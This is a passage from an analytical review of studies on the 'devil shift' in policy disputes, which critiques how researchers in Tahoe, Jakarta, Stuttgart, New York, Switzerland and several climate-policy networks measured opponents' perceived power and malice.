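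The most useful precedent was Davis and Davis's study of people concerned with public lands in Wyoming. Environmentalists and commercial users each generally thought their opponents were stronger than most other people in the policy community did. This is better evidence than a disagreement between the two sides about who is stronger, because it includes the views of people outside the dispute. Unless those people underrated the two groups, both sides were exaggerating their opponents' strength.

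The Tahoe survey tested the devil shift on 200 insiders. According to Nilsson and colleagues, participants mistrusted their opponents' motives and behaviour, but the results only partly supported the claim that they misjudged their opponents' power.

The survey strongly suggests that insiders do not think well of their opponents, but it is hard to tell how much of their suspicion was mistaken without an independent measure of a developer's motives.

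The weaker result on power doesn't fit well with the argument from memory, which implies that insiders with twenty years of defeats behind them should be especially prone to exaggerate their opponents' strength. Perhaps they had too much evidence to the contrary, since anyone at Tahoe could see which projects the authorities had approved or refused. They had no similar record for checking their opponents' motives.

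A question about strength may also mix perceptions of opponents' power with perceptions of officials' bias. Sabatier and colleagues point out that environmentalists and commercial users each thought the other had captured the public land agencies. Each side may have seen its opponents as stronger, the officials as biased, or both. A developer might accurately judge the environmentalists' money and support but wrongly think that the planning staff secretly work for them. Whether he overestimates their power depends on whether support from officials counts as part of it.

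Researchers went back to Tahoe for later surveys, but for some time few people tested the claim anywhere else.

### Jakarta: three kinds of devil

Leong (2015), in *Persistently Biased*, looked for the devil shift among people who opposed the privatisation of Jakarta's water supply. These opponents had many reasons to be angry. Leong's doctoral thesis, *Dynamics of Institutional Change* (2012), describes the history of the contracts in some detail, which helps in judging whether anyone exaggerated.

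In 1995 President Suharto ordered his public works minister to privatise Jakarta's water. The government divided the city in half and, without an open tender, gave one half to Suez of France and the other to Thames of Britain for 25 years. Thames had allied itself with Suharto's eldest son, who owned a fifth of the company they formed. Suez had chosen as its partner a conglomerate founded by one of Suharto's close allies. The World Bank supported the privatisation at first but withdrew when it learned that there would be no competition for the contracts.

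The terms were generous to the companies. PAM Jaya, the public water utility, had to pay them a charge calculated to give them a return of 22%, however much it collected from customers. The government also carried the exchange-rate risk. Within a month of the signing, the Asian financial crisis began, and the dollar rose from 2,300 rupiah in July 1997 to more than 14,000 in February 1998. After riots forced Suharto out, local authorities cancelled the contracts, but they revived them after the companies threatened to sue and asked their own governments to apply pressure.

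PAM Jaya then raised prices by 35% in 2001, 40% in 2003 and 30% in 2004, which together multiplied the price by almost two and a half. A revised contract relaxed the companies' targets for leaks and coverage to levels worse than the public utility had achieved before privatisation. When Leong wrote the thesis, only about 43% of the city had a water connection, and people with a connection had water about two-thirds of the time.

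To study how people saw all this, Leong used Q methodology, which groups people by how they rank a set of statements. In the thesis, residents sorted 50 statements about the water supply on a scale from −2 (disagree) to 2 (agree). Each resident had to place six statements at each end, ten at −1, ten at 1, and 18 at 0. A computer program then compared each resident's ranking with every other's to find groups of people with similar rankings.

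The fixed places make the comparison simple. Every ranking has an average of zero and the same spread, so if *d* is the difference between the scores that two people give a statement, the correlation between their rankings is

*r* = 1 − Σ*d*² ÷ 136,

where the sum runs over all 50 statements. Two people with identical rankings have a correlation of 1. If they agree on everything except that each puts at the top a statement which the other puts at the bottom, the two differences of 4 contribute 32 to the sum, and the correlation falls to about 0.76.

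The same fixed places limit what the method can reveal about a devil shift. A person must put 16 statements on the positive side and 16 on the negative side whether she agrees with every accusation against the companies or thinks they are mostly fine, so everyone's average is zero. The rankings therefore show which complaints she finds more convincing than others, but not how hostile she is overall or whether she is more hostile than the facts justify.

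The thesis describes seven groups of opinion. Their typical scores for some of the statements look like this:

| Statement (shortened) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The companies have not kept their promises to improve | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| The contract protects the companies too much and ignores consumers | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Privatisation is exploitation that benefits only foreign companies | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
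| Suharto's son pushed to bring in the private sector | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| The government does not want to be responsible for providing water | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Corruption within the management is also to blame | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These residents don't seem to have believed every accusation against the companies. None of the seven groups put the accusation of exploitation among the six statements it agreed with most, and three put it on the negative side. Three groups also leaned against the statement about Suharto's son, even though he had owned part of the business. The second group strongly rejected the claim that the contract protected the companies too much, a claim Leong more or less agreed with after reading its terms. In these cases, some residents seem to have been less suspicious than the record would have allowed, although a low score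 may only mean that they cared more about other complaints.

It is unclear how many people took part. The thesis gives the number as 24 in one place and 50 in another, and assigns 36 people to the seven groups. It also mentions 75 survey interviews in three countries, which fits 24 better than 50. The discrepancy matters less than it would in an opinion poll, because Q methodology is meant to find out what views exist, not how common they are. The results therefore don't show what percentage of Jakarta's population holds each view.

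Leong makes a stronger claim in the 2015 article, which identifies seven "discourse coalitions", or groups with a shared way of talking about the issue, within the movement against privatisation. Leong reports that they showed both halves of the devil shift, underestimating their own resources compared with their opponents' and exaggerating how unreasonable their opponents were. They pictured the enemy in three different ways, as a profiteer, a Goliath or an ineffectual governor.

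Leong argues that these pictures are more convincing in combination, which helps explain why otherwise rational people keep believing unreasonable things about their opponents. For example, people could take a rise in the price of water as confirmation that the companies are greedy. If the companies then threaten a lawsuit and get their contracts back, they seem too strong to beat, and if the regulator fails to stop them, the government seems useless. Almost any bad news fits at least one of the three pictures, while good news has to contradict all of them at once.

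But each picture also fits much of the history. One of the seven views in the thesis is that the companies care more about profits than about what residents need. Leong calls this "not an unreasonable conclusion", given that prices had gone up and service was still below what the contract required. Someone who believes it may be unfair to individual managers but is not obviously mistaken. The companies had also increased the number of connections by 31%, so a resident who thought they had done nothing would have been wrong.

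The companies in Jakarta were powerful enough to revive cancelled contracts, but they were much less successful at raising prices. The regulator could recommend an increase but not impose one, the governor refused to approve it, and an adjustment due in 2002 took about three years to settle. By the time of the thesis, the government owed one of the companies about $65 million. The companies had won the most important fight, but an opponent who said that they always got their way would have been exaggerating.

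The image of the ineffectual governor doesn't fit the devil shift well. According to the theory, people overestimate their opponents' power, but this figure is held in contempt for having too little. Residents who saw the government this way could have been right, since its own regulator had no power to enforce a price. If they were wrong, they underestimated the government's power, which is the opposite of the error that the theory's power dimension predicts.

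The Jakarta research shows what forms hostility takes and that people on one side can disagree about who the villain is, but it is much weaker evidence that they misjudged anyone. The 2015 study also covered only the opponents of privatisation, so it can't show whether the companies and officials had an equally distorted picture of them. Nilsson and colleagues list that study as confirming both halves of the devil shift, but a ranking of opinions isn't strong enough evidence to confirm the half about power.

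### Stuttgart: the view from both sides

Vogeler and Bandelow studied both coalitions in a dispute over Stuttgart 21, a project to replace the city's main railway station with an underground one. Opponents objected to the demolition of part of a protected building and to construction in the palace park. Supporters promised faster trains, a new district, more green space and jobs. The dispute was unusually bitter for a railway project. Blumenberg's *Wutbürger für immer* ("Enraged citizens forever", 2017) followed anger over the station, the procedure and politics in general from 2011 to 2015.

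Vogeler and Bandelow examined how each side perceived its own motives and actions and those of its opponents. Their study covers the malice dimension of the devil shift and an angel shift in virtue. They did not try to explain the whole phenomenon, and we can't tell from their analysis whether either side overestimated the other's power.

Asking both sides is clearly better than asking one, because if each considers itself more honest than the other, at least one must be wrong. But the mistake may be thinking too badly of the other side or too well of one's own.

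Suppose, as an invented example, that the project's supporters rate their own honesty at 8 out of 10 and the opponents rate it at 3. If a fully informed judge would rate it at 6, the supporters overrate themselves by two points and the opponents underrate them by three. If the judge would rate it at 3, the opponents are exactly right and the whole gap is an angel shift. The survey can't distinguish these cases because the supporters' and opponents' ratings are the same in both.

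Vogeler and Bandelow found that the strongest predictor of a hostile picture of the other side was how radical someone's beliefs were about the policy itself. This held for misperceptions in both directions, so both protesters and committed supporters of the station were prone to them.

This seems plausible, and it would matter in practice because it suggests that a coalition's most radical members are poor judges of what the other side is like. But the correlation has more than one possible explanation. Radical beliefs may distort what people see. Or people may first decide that the railway company is lying to them and become radical as a result. If the company did mislead them, their suspicion may be justified.

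Another possible explanation is that some people tend to choose the ends of a rating scale and others prefer the middle. Suppose two opponents of the station hold the same opinions. On a scale from 1 to 7, one answers "1" when asked whether it should be built and whether its supporters are honest, while the other answers "3" to both questions. The first will look both more radical and more hostile, although they differ only in how they use the scale. A researcher could check for this by asking about something unrelated to the station and seeing whether the same people gave extreme answers.

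Anger at how the authorities made the decision might also lead someone with moderate views about trains to doubt the officials' motives, with or without good reason. If people are angry about procedure, a better station would do little to change how they see the other side, but a fairer process might.

A state referendum could have served as a rough benchmark for testing the claim about power in Stuttgart. In November 2011, 58.9% of voters in Baden-Württemberg rejected a law to withdraw funding from the project. The state's premier, Winfried Kretschmann of the Greens, admitted that evening that the opponents had lost. An opponent who had said beforehand that most voters sided with the supporters would have been right. The vote can't confirm whether an opponent who attributed this to the railway company's influence was also right, because it doesn't show who persuaded people to reject the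 law.

### New York: losing and overestimating

Katz focused on power instead of malice in studying New York's dispute over hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which releases gas from rock by pumping in fluid at high pressure. The state government decided in 2014 to ban large-scale fracking. Katz used a survey of people involved in the debate to build a measure of how far, and in which direction, someone misjudges the influence of others.

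A devil shift is an error in one direction, so the direction of each error matters as well as its size. Suppose four lobbyists judge an opponent whose influence is really 6 out of 10. If two say 8 and two say 4, each is wrong by two points, but their average is exactly right, so the group shows no devil shift. If all four say 8, each is still wrong by two points, but they all overestimate the opponent. A measure that ignored direction would treat the two groups as equal.

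Katz found that misperceptions of relative influence were common. They were most closely associated with having lost on policy and with holding relatively extreme beliefs. The measure also covered exaggeration of allies' influence, so it could include people who overestimated both sides rather than only their opponents.

The link with extreme beliefs resembles the one in Stuttgart, but it concerns influence rather than motives. The link with losing is more interesting for the theory, because it is the best evidence so far from a real dispute that defeats make opponents look stronger than they are.

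Losing to opponents is a good reason to think they are powerful. Suppose a lobbyist starts out thinking it equally likely that her opponents win 50% or 80% of their fights against her, and then she loses three in a row. The probability of three straight losses is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 if the sides are equal, and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 if the opponents are stronger. She should now think there is about an 80% chance that they are stronger, since 0.512 ÷ (0.512 + 0.125) is about 0.8. The evidence justifies this rise from 50%, and she would show a devil shift only if she went further than the evidence allowed.

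This objection is weaker than it looks when the defeat is public. Everyone in the debate knows whether the state has banned fracking. If the losers conclude from the ban that environmental groups are extremely influential, the winners have the same evidence and should reach a similar conclusion about themselves. If the two sides' estimates differ widely, at least one side has drawn the wrong lesson. It could be the winners, who may prefer to think that they won because they were right.

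Smaller defeats, however, may be visible only to the side that lost. A gas company knows about every meeting an official cancelled and every amendment that disappeared from a draft, while its opponents may know about none of them. The losers can then know more about the other side's influence than anyone else in the dispute, and comparing their view with everyone else's would treat that knowledge as bias.

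The causation might also run the other way. People who exaggerate their opponents' power may report more losses, because what counts as a loss is partly a matter of interpretation. A landowner who thinks that environmentalists control the state government may see a compromise as another defeat, while her neighbour sees it as a reasonable deal. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to question the same people before and after a decision that went against some of them.

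If the measure's standard comes from what participants say about each other, it can't detect a mistake they all share. It would still identify people who see things differently from their colleagues, and these were disproportionately those who had lost or held extreme positions. Other researchers have studied the same conflict through Twitter messages.

### What the studies called power and malice

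Only two of the four studies covered both dimensions, and even those two did not mean quite the same thing by them.

| Study | People covered | What "power" meant | What "malice" meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabatier and colleagues, Lake Tahoe | 200 participants in policy | Opponents' strength | Illegitimate motives and unreasonable behaviour |
| Leong, Jakarta | Opponents of privatisation | Own side's resources compared with opponents' | Opponents' unreasonableness |
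| Vogeler and Bandelow, Stuttgart | Both coalitions | Outside the analysis | Bad motives and actions |
| Katz, New York | Participants in the fracking debate | Relative influence of opponents and allies | Outside the measure |

The difference between Tahoe and Jakarta on power is easy to miss. A group that underestimates its own resources will think its opponents have the advantage, even if it judges them correctly. Such a group has lost confidence and would need to learn more about its own strength, while a group that overestimates its opponents' strength needs better information about them. Asking who is stronger can't distinguish these two errors, and neither can a measure of relative influence unless it also reports them separately.

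None of the studies had an independent record of whether opponents acted with malice. Leong's thesis on Jakarta came closest, because it describes the contracts and what followed, and that record often supported the accusations. In Stuttgart, the researchers could compare how each side saw itself with how its opponents saw it, and the two views conflicted. The Tahoe survey established that people mistrusted one another. Together, these findings are strong evidence of hostility but only moderate evidence that the suspicion was misplaced.

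Fischer and colleagues wrote that their results, like those of earlier studies, offered less evidence for the power dimension than for the malice dimension. That is a fair description of Tahoe. But the malice dimension may look stronger partly because it is harder to test. Researchers can check a claim about power against votes, permits and other people's opinions, but they rarely have evidence that could refute a claim about malice.

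These surveys studied conflicts that were already heated, so they can show what a devil shift looks like but are poor evidence of how common it is. Tahoe had seen about twenty years of intense conflict when the survey took place. In Jakarta, Leong wanted to explain opposition that seemed intractable. Stuttgart 21 had led German newspapers to write about a new type of angry citizen. Katz presented the New York fracking study as timely because debates about energy and the environment had become so polarised.

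For example, suppose that 20 of 100 local water disputes are bitter, and that a devil shift occurs in 16 of those 20 and in 8 of the other 80. It occurs in 24% of all the disputes, but a researcher who studies only the bitter ones will find it in 80% of them. She may also decide not to write an article about a case where she doesn't find it.

Studying only bitter conflicts also obscures how bitterness affects opponents' judgments of each other. In all four places people had fought for years, and the stakes were high enough to make them organise, lose money or protest in the streets. If they misjudged each other, the cause might be the length of the conflict, the size of the stakes, or simply being on different sides. Finding out which would require comparing these cases with calmer disputes, such as disagreements over a pension rule or a tax schedule.

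## Surveys that compare perceptions with measured power and beliefs

Fischer and colleagues studied calmer disputes, which the surveys of bitter conflicts had left out. They compared nine political decisions in Switzerland, including a pension reform and a programme of spending cuts, and checked organisations' views of their opponents against measures of those opponents' power and beliefs. As far as they knew, theirs was the first statistical test of the devil shift across several policy areas.

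They considered Switzerland an unlikely place to find a devil shift because Swiss politics depends on sharing power and seeking compromise. Opponents there deal with each other often, so they should have fewer illusions about each other. They argued that if a devil shift appears even in Switzerland, it is probably stronger in more competitive political systems.

### How the Swiss study worked

To choose the cases, Fischer and colleagues asked experts to rate the importance of the 342 laws and constitutional amendments that the Swiss parliament dealt with between October 2001 and October 2006. They asked officials, journalists, professors and the staff of parties and interest groups to rate each one from 1 to 5, and 87 replied. The nine highest-rated decisions included the two already mentioned, laws on nuclear energy, telecommunications and immigration, a reform of how the federal government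 and the cantons divide money and duties, and the creation of a fund for roads and railways. The other two were agreements with the European Union, one on the free movement of people from ten new member states and one on the Schengen and Dublin rules for borders and asylum.

The researchers then held 212 face-to-face interviews, mostly in the first half of 2008, each with the person best able to speak for an organisation that had taken part in one of the decisions. Each interviewee received a list of the participants and marked those that had been very influential. They also marked those whose preferences had converged with or diverged from their own organisation's, and those they had worked with closely.

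To identify coalitions, the researchers used a computer program to sort the organisations in each dispute into groups, based on the marks for convergence and divergence. The aim was to have only convergence within groups and only divergence between them. No arrangement was perfect, so they used the number of groups that left the fewest marks out of place. Within each group, they then kept only the organisations that cooperated with each other, directly or through a shared partner, and counted cooperation only if both sides reported it. This left 142 organisations in two to four coalitions per dispute. Some coalitions had only one member. In the dispute over the road and rail fund, ten organisations formed one coalition and three others each counted as a separate coalition.

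Each of the 142 received two scores. For an organisation *b*, let *P*ₚ be the share of its opponents who called it very influential, and *P*ᵣ the share of all participants who did, which is its reputational power. The score on the power dimension is

power gap = *P*ₚ − *P*ᵣ.

Let *D*ₚ be the share of opponents who said that their preferences diverged from *b*'s, and *D*ᵣ the average distance between their beliefs and *b*'s according to a separate measure. The score on the malice dimension, which here covers only exaggerated disagreement, is

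belief gap = *D*ₚ − *D*ᵣ.

The separate measure came from a question about results. Each organisation said how satisfied it was with the outcome on between four and seven issues in the dispute, from 1 (fully satisfied) to 4 (not satisfied at all). If *s* stands for these answers and there were *m* issues, the distance between organisations *a* and *b* is

Σ|*s*ₐ − *s*ᵦ| ÷ 3*m*,

where 3*m* is the largest total difference possible. If a trade union answers 4, 4, 3 and 2 on four issues and a party answers 2, 3, 1 and 2, their answers differ by 2 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 5 out of a possible 12, and the distance is about 0.42.

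Fischer and colleagues illustrate both scores with the Radical Democratic Party, a centre-right party that took part in the pension reform. Of all the participants, 87% called the party very influential, compared with 100% of its opponents on the left, so its power gap was 1.00 − 0.87 = 0.13. The left's perceived distance from the party averaged 0.89, while the distance based on the satisfaction answers was 0.45, so the belief gap was 0.44.

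The averages for the nine disputes look like this:

| Dispute | Type of conflict | Average power gap | Average belief gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Socio-economic | −0.07 | 0.24 |
| Telecommunications | Socio-economic | −0.04 | 0.31 |
| Pensions | Socio-economic | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Federal and cantonal finances | Socio-economic | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Spending cuts | Socio-economic | 0.04 | 0.40 |
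| Immigration law | Other | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Road and rail fund | Other | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Free movement of people | Other | −0.11 | 0.23 |
| Schengen and Dublin | Other | −0.04 | 0.10 |

None of the average power gaps was significantly above zero. Five were below zero, three of them significantly, so in those disputes opponents were less likely than participants in general to call an organisation influential. The belief gap was significant in every dispute except those over immigration law and Schengen.

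The result on power differs from other researchers' findings. The Wyoming study that Sabatier and colleagues cite made nearly the same comparison and found overestimates, and Katz found that misjudged influence was common in New York's fracking dispute. Those disputes may have been more hostile, but the Swiss way of measuring power can also hide overestimates.

### Which organisations their opponents misjudge

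The gaps varied more among organisations in the same dispute than between disputes, which accounted for only 10% of the variation in the power gap and 27% in the belief gap. Fischer and colleagues used regressions to estimate how each gap differed by type of organisation and type of dispute, holding the other factors constant.

| Comparison | Change in power gap | Change in belief gap |
|---|---|---|
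| Political party rather than a state body, canton or scientific expert | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| Interest group rather than a state body, canton or scientific expert | +0.05 (not significant) | +0.10 |
| Organisation that everyone calls influential rather than one that nobody does | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.26 |
| Dispute with the most venue shopping rather than the least | +0.19 | +0.15 (not significant) |
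| Socio-economic dispute rather than another type | +0.10 | +0.16 |

These scores measure how much opponents misjudge each organisation, not how well it judges others. Opponents misjudge parties more than they misjudge state bodies. Fischer and colleagues had expected parties and interest groups to be "more affected", partly because exaggerating an enemy's power helps them rally their members. But that is a reason for parties to misjudge others, so testing it would have required scoring each organisation on its own mistakes.

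The same problem affects their suggestion that state bodies could mediate between coalitions because the devil shift affects these bodies less. The evidence shows that other organisations misjudge state bodies less, which is useful in a mediator, but officials may still have a distorted view of the coalitions. The scores also cannot show whether people who lose overestimate the winners, since that too depends on how the losers judge others.

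Devil shift scores were higher in socio-economic disputes on both dimensions, but opponents did not meaningfully overestimate each other's power in either those disputes or the others. The average power gap was 0.006 across the five socio-economic disputes, where opponents rated each other's influence much as everyone else did, and −0.055 across the other four, where they rated it a little lower. Fischer and colleagues had expected higher scores in socio-economic disputes because such conflicts are old and directly affect people's material interests, and they may be right about the cause.

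The result on venue shopping is the weakest in the study. Venue shopping means taking a dispute to whichever forum looks most favourable, but Fischer and colleagues measured the average share of non-state organisations that took part in the stages before a bill reached parliament, such as expert committees and consultations. This ranged from 28% for nuclear energy to 48% for the road and rail fund. A high figure could mean that losing groups were looking for a friendlier forum, or that the government had invited everybody to the same meetings. If the government had invited everybody, the result would mean that opponents misjudged each other's power more where more of them took part, and that contact at meetings didn't correct their views.

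The result is also fragile. The effects of venue shopping and conflict type on the power gap each disappeared when the researchers left the other factor out of the analysis. They trace the overlap between the two factors mainly to the road and rail fund, which was very open and did not follow the usual left-right division. They also warn that nine disputes are few for this kind of model, which makes false positives more likely. With a different method of calculating uncertainty, venue shopping had a significant effect on the belief gap as well.

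### How much of the belief gap is real?

The belief gaps look large, but the method would produce some of them even if nobody had misjudged anyone. Fischer and colleagues used the same marks for convergence and divergence both to decide who was an opponent and to measure how far apart opponents thought they were.

Sorting pairs of organisations into allies and opponents by their own answers can create an apparent devil shift even when perceptions are accurate on average. In an extreme example, 100 pairs each have a real distance of 0.5. They find it hard to say whether their preferences converge (scored 0) or diverge (scored 1), and half of the pairs choose each answer, so the average perceived distance is also 0.5. A researcher who classifies the 50 pairs who answered "diverge" as opponents finds a devil shift of 0.5, because their perceived distance is 1 and their real distance is 0.5.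 The other 50 pairs, whom she classifies as allies, appear to underestimate their disagreement by the same amount.

The Swiss coalitions were less artificial than this. The computer program sorted whole organisations instead of pairs, so some opponents had not marked each other as divergent. Many of the marks must also have reflected real disagreements. But this sorting tends to make the belief gap larger.

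The form of the question also tends to exaggerate perceived distance. Interviewees could say only whether preferences diverged, while the satisfaction measure could take many values between 0 and 1. A union that disagrees with a party on two issues out of five can reasonably say that their preferences diverge, and its answer then counts as the greatest possible distance. Fischer and colleagues tried to correct for this difference in format by averaging the answers of all an organisation's opponents. This works if the opponents give different answers. If they all call any distance above 0.3 "divergent", and the real distance is 0.45, the average is still 1.

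Satisfaction is also a doubtful substitute for beliefs. If a union wants a retirement age of 62, employers want 68, and parliament settles on 65, the union and the employers may both say they are not satisfied at all. Their measured distance on that issue is then zero, although their positions are six years apart. The error can also go the other way, because two organisations that want the same thing can differ in satisfaction if one had expected a worse result. But compromises that disappoint both sides are common in Switzerland, and these make opponents look closer than they are.

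The measure of the power gap has none of these three faults. It compares answers to a yes-or-no question with the average of answers to the same question, and it uses a different question to identify opponents. The study's main contrast is that it found a clear devil shift on beliefs and hardly any on power, but this may be partly because it measured beliefs in a way that favours finding a devil shift. A fairer test would be to ask each organisation for its position on every issue and have its opponents guess that position on the same scale, much as Robinson and colleagues did with students in their abortion study.

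The sizes of the belief gaps are therefore not very informative. Comparisons between the gaps are more useful, because a flaw that adds roughly the same amount to every gap doesn't change which gaps are larger. People probably did exaggerate disagreement more in socio-economic disputes than in the others, although the clearer left-right division in those disputes may also have led them to mark more opponents as divergent.

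The high scores of influential organisations may have another explanation. Interviewees know where a large party stands, but may not have marked a small association as either convergent or divergent. If an unmarked organisation counts as not divergent, the small association's belief gap will be lower even if its opponents understand it no better. The most convincing finding about organisations is the one on political parties, because it also appears on the power dimension, where these problems don't arise.

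### What the power benchmark can hide

Unlike the Swedish wildlife surveys, the Swiss study bases reputational power on all 212 interviews, including those with organisations that belonged to no coalition. But it also counts the opponents' own answers, which makes their error look smaller. In the pension dispute, 20 of 23 organisations (87%) named the Radical Democratic Party. If five of the 23 belonged to the left and all five named the party, then 15 of the other 18 (83%) did too. The left would then differ by 0.17 from everyone else, rather than by 0.13 from the whole group.

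The measure also leaves little room to overestimate a powerful organisation. Because 87% of the participants had named the party, its gap could not have exceeded 0.13, although its opponents could have underestimated it by much more. This may be why influential organisations did not have larger power gaps, even though opponents have most reason to fear them.

Memory is another difficulty. Oliver, in *“Being important” or “Knowing the Important”*, warns that when researchers ask people to nominate key players, the answers may be incomplete or suffer from recall bias, and that such errors are unlikely to be random. Errors that respondents share don't cancel out in an average, as random ones mostly would. By 2008 the Swiss interviewees knew how every dispute had ended, and they may have remembered the winners as influential because they had won. Fischer and colleagues chose important decisions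 partly because, they argue, people remember them well. That probably helps interviewees recall who took part more than it helps them judge who influenced the outcome.

The largest problem may be that the measure of reputational power includes allies' ratings, which can also be too high. Suppose an organisation has ten opponents and ten allies, and that well-informed people would call it influential half the time. Six opponents and seven allies call it influential, so opponents overestimate it by 0.10 and allies by 0.20. Its reputational power is 13 out of 20, or 0.65, and the Swiss formula gives a power gap of 0.60 − 0.65 = −0.05. The opponents appear to underestimate the organisation, even though they overestimate it, because its allies overestimate it more.

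The negative power gaps in Switzerland could have arisen in this way. They could also be accurate, if opponents really did underestimate each other's influence. The study does show that opponents were no more likely than participants in general to call an organisation very influential. That counts against the idea that policy opponents everywhere exaggerate each other's power, but it doesn't establish that the Swiss judged each other's power correctly.

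### Separating devils from angels

Gronow, Satoh and Ylä-Anttila suggest in *The Devil Shift and Brokerage Roles* that researchers have struggled to find significant effects because the devil shift and the angel shift can cancel each other out. They use "angel shift" to mean inflating the influence of one's own coalition partners. They present a way to measure both shifts at once, using surveys of the most important organisations in climate policy in Finland, Sweden, Germany and Japan.

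The organisations named the participants they considered influential. The researchers also combined each organisation's positions on climate policy into a single score, and used the difference between two organisations' scores to measure how strongly they opposed each other. This avoids the circular step in the Swiss study, because opposition depends on the organisations' policy positions and not on whether they call each other opponents. It also avoids drawing a sharp line between the camps, so an electricity company can count as a strong opponent of one environmental group and only a mild opponent of another.

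To decide whether an organisation had overestimated another, Gronow and colleagues adapted the chi-square test, which compares observed counts with the counts to expect if two things were unrelated. In its usual form, the expected value for one organisation naming another is

(names given by the first × times others name the second) ÷ all names given.

Suppose the organisations in a survey give 200 names in total, and 12 of those names are the same environmental group. An industry association that names 15 organisations has an expected value of 15 × 12 ÷ 200 = 0.9 for naming the group, and a company that names only five has an expected value of 0.3. If both name the group, the company is 0.7 above its expected value and the association only 0.1. The Swiss formula would treat the two answers alike, even though the association calls nearly everyone influential, so its answer is weak evidence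 of how it sees this group.

The expected value still comes from the participants' own answers, so the study can't detect an error that they all share. It also covers only influence, so it can't show whether opponents misjudged each other's motives or beliefs.

### Opponents who stand in front of other opponents

Gronow and colleagues also thought the devil shift might depend on who is connected to whom. They used Gould and Fernandez's 1989 classification of brokers, in which a broker is someone who connects two others who have no direct connection. Unlike a policy broker, this kind of broker need not seek compromise. Gronow and colleagues expected the devil shift to be strongest towards a gatekeeper, an opponent who is connected to other opponents one doesn't deal with directly.

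For example, a cement company might talk regularly to one large environmental group, which works with eight smaller groups that the company never meets. When one of the smaller groups persuades a legislator to tighten a bill, the company sees only that the environmentalists have won, and credits the large group. After a few such episodes, it may think the large group can get almost anything it wants.

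In all four countries, organisations showed a significantly greater devil shift towards opponents who were gatekeepers from their point of view. The researchers tested this with a regression designed for networks, because ordinary regression assumes that observations are independent, whereas one organisation's answers all reflect the same habits and contacts. The network version repeatedly shuffles which organisation is which and recalculates the results to see how often chance alone would produce an effect as large as the observed one.

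The result is unlikely to be a fluke because it appears in four countries, two in the same part of Europe but one in East Asia. It also suggests that psychology doesn't fully explain the error. Two companies with equally suspicious managers could misjudge the same environmental group to different degrees, depending on which of the group's partners they know. An average over a whole coalition, such as the Swiss scores, could hide large errors about a few gatekeepers.

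However, the gatekeeper may really be as influential as the company thinks. A group that coordinates eight others can offer a deal on their behalf or block one, and the company that negotiates with it has seen this. Other participants, who have never had to bargain with the group, may underestimate it. The causation could also run the other way, if companies seek out opponents they already consider powerful and those groups become gatekeepers as a result. A survey at a single point in time can't rule this out, and a significant result doesn't show how much of the total error gatekeepers account for.

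If hidden connections do cause the error, more meetings with the gatekeeper might not correct it, and the company would do better to meet some of the smaller groups. The three researchers later wrote a journal article with Weible on social networks and misjudged influence, *Of devils, angels and brokers* (2022), according to Hitotsubashi University's *SATOH Keiichi* page.

### Why some organisations look influential

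How good a benchmark reputational power is depends on why people call someone influential. *Network ties, institutional roles and advocacy tactics* (Wagner, Ocelík and colleagues, 2021) examines those reasons in climate policy in Czechia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Portugal and Sweden. It uses a statistical model that estimates how likely one organisation is to name another as influential, given the characteristics of both and the pattern of connections around them.

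Wagner and colleagues found that an organisation's connections and institutional role, such as authority over decisions, predicted its perceived influence better than its tactics did. They studied both insider tactics, such as lobbying and supplying technical expertise, and outsider tactics, such as petitions and media campaigns. They had expected insider tactics to matter more in countries where the government tightly controls policy than in those where many groups have access, but found no consistent pattern.

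This partly supports Fischer and colleagues' choice of benchmark. A ministry that can write regulations has power, and participants notice it. The earlier research that Wagner and colleagues review is consistent with this. Ingold and Leifeld studied five policy networks and found that organisations had a greater reputation for influence if they had seats on more committees or lay on many of the shortest paths between other organisations.

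More worryingly, the same review reports Heaney's finding that interest groups in American health policy considered others influential when they communicated with them, worked on the same issues or belonged to the same coalition. It also reports Fischer and Sciarini's finding that people attribute power to organisations that share their policy preferences. If participants generally name their friends and contacts, allies will raise an organisation's reputational power and its opponents will seem to underestimate it, a pattern that resembles the negative power gaps in Switzerland.

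This can happen even when people aren't vain about their own side. A conservation group sees its partner's staff drafting amendments and meeting ministers, but learns of an opponent's work only from the newspaper. It may name the partner because it has better evidence of the partner's work. Researchers can't distinguish this from wishful thinking using the surveys alone, because they would also need to know what each organisation had seen of the others.

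Contact could also help explain the result on gatekeepers, since a gatekeeper is by definition an opponent one is in touch with, and people tend to name their contacts. To show that the hidden partners matter, one has to compare gatekeepers with opponents who are equally close contacts but have no such partners.

The weak results for tactics could mean that petitions and media campaigns rarely bring much influence, or that participants overlook this kind of influence. Suppose a small campaign group spends three years persuading voters that a coal tax is fair, and a minister then introduces one. The people involved in the decision will remember the minister, the ministry's economists and perhaps the industry lobbyist who won an exemption, but hardly any will name the campaign group. An opponent who insists that the group was behind the tax will then appear to show the devil shift, even though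 he is right.

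## Repeated surveys: whether cooperation reduces the devil shift

If a devil shift lasts because people avoid opponents they mistrust, years of working together should weaken it. Researchers have tested this by surveying people in the same conflict more than once, with mixed results. At Lake Tahoe, fewer people showed a devil shift after the opposing sides had negotiated a plan for the area. In Sweden, hunters and conservationists sat on the same committees for years, but each side still tended to see the other as stronger.

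The advocacy coalition framework doesn't clearly predict whether cooperation reduces the devil shift. Sabatier and Weible admitted that its account of how people think explained well why policy conflicts escalate and continue, but needed changes to explain how they calm down. They therefore added negotiated agreements between coalitions to the framework as another route to major policy change.

### Lake Tahoe after the 1987 plan

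Policy-making at Tahoe was highly adversarial until the mid-1980s. In 1987 the participants negotiated a new management plan, and carrying it out led them to work more cooperatively. In a 2011 study, Weible, Siddiki and Pierce compared surveys from before and after this change. Fischer and colleagues report that the number of people showing a devil shift fell over time, and they date the surveys to 1984, 1990 and 2004. The last date is doubtful, because Weible and Sabatier (2009), in *Coalitions, Science, and Belief Change*, used Tahoe surveys from 1984 and 2001. Either way, one survey came before the plan and two came after it.

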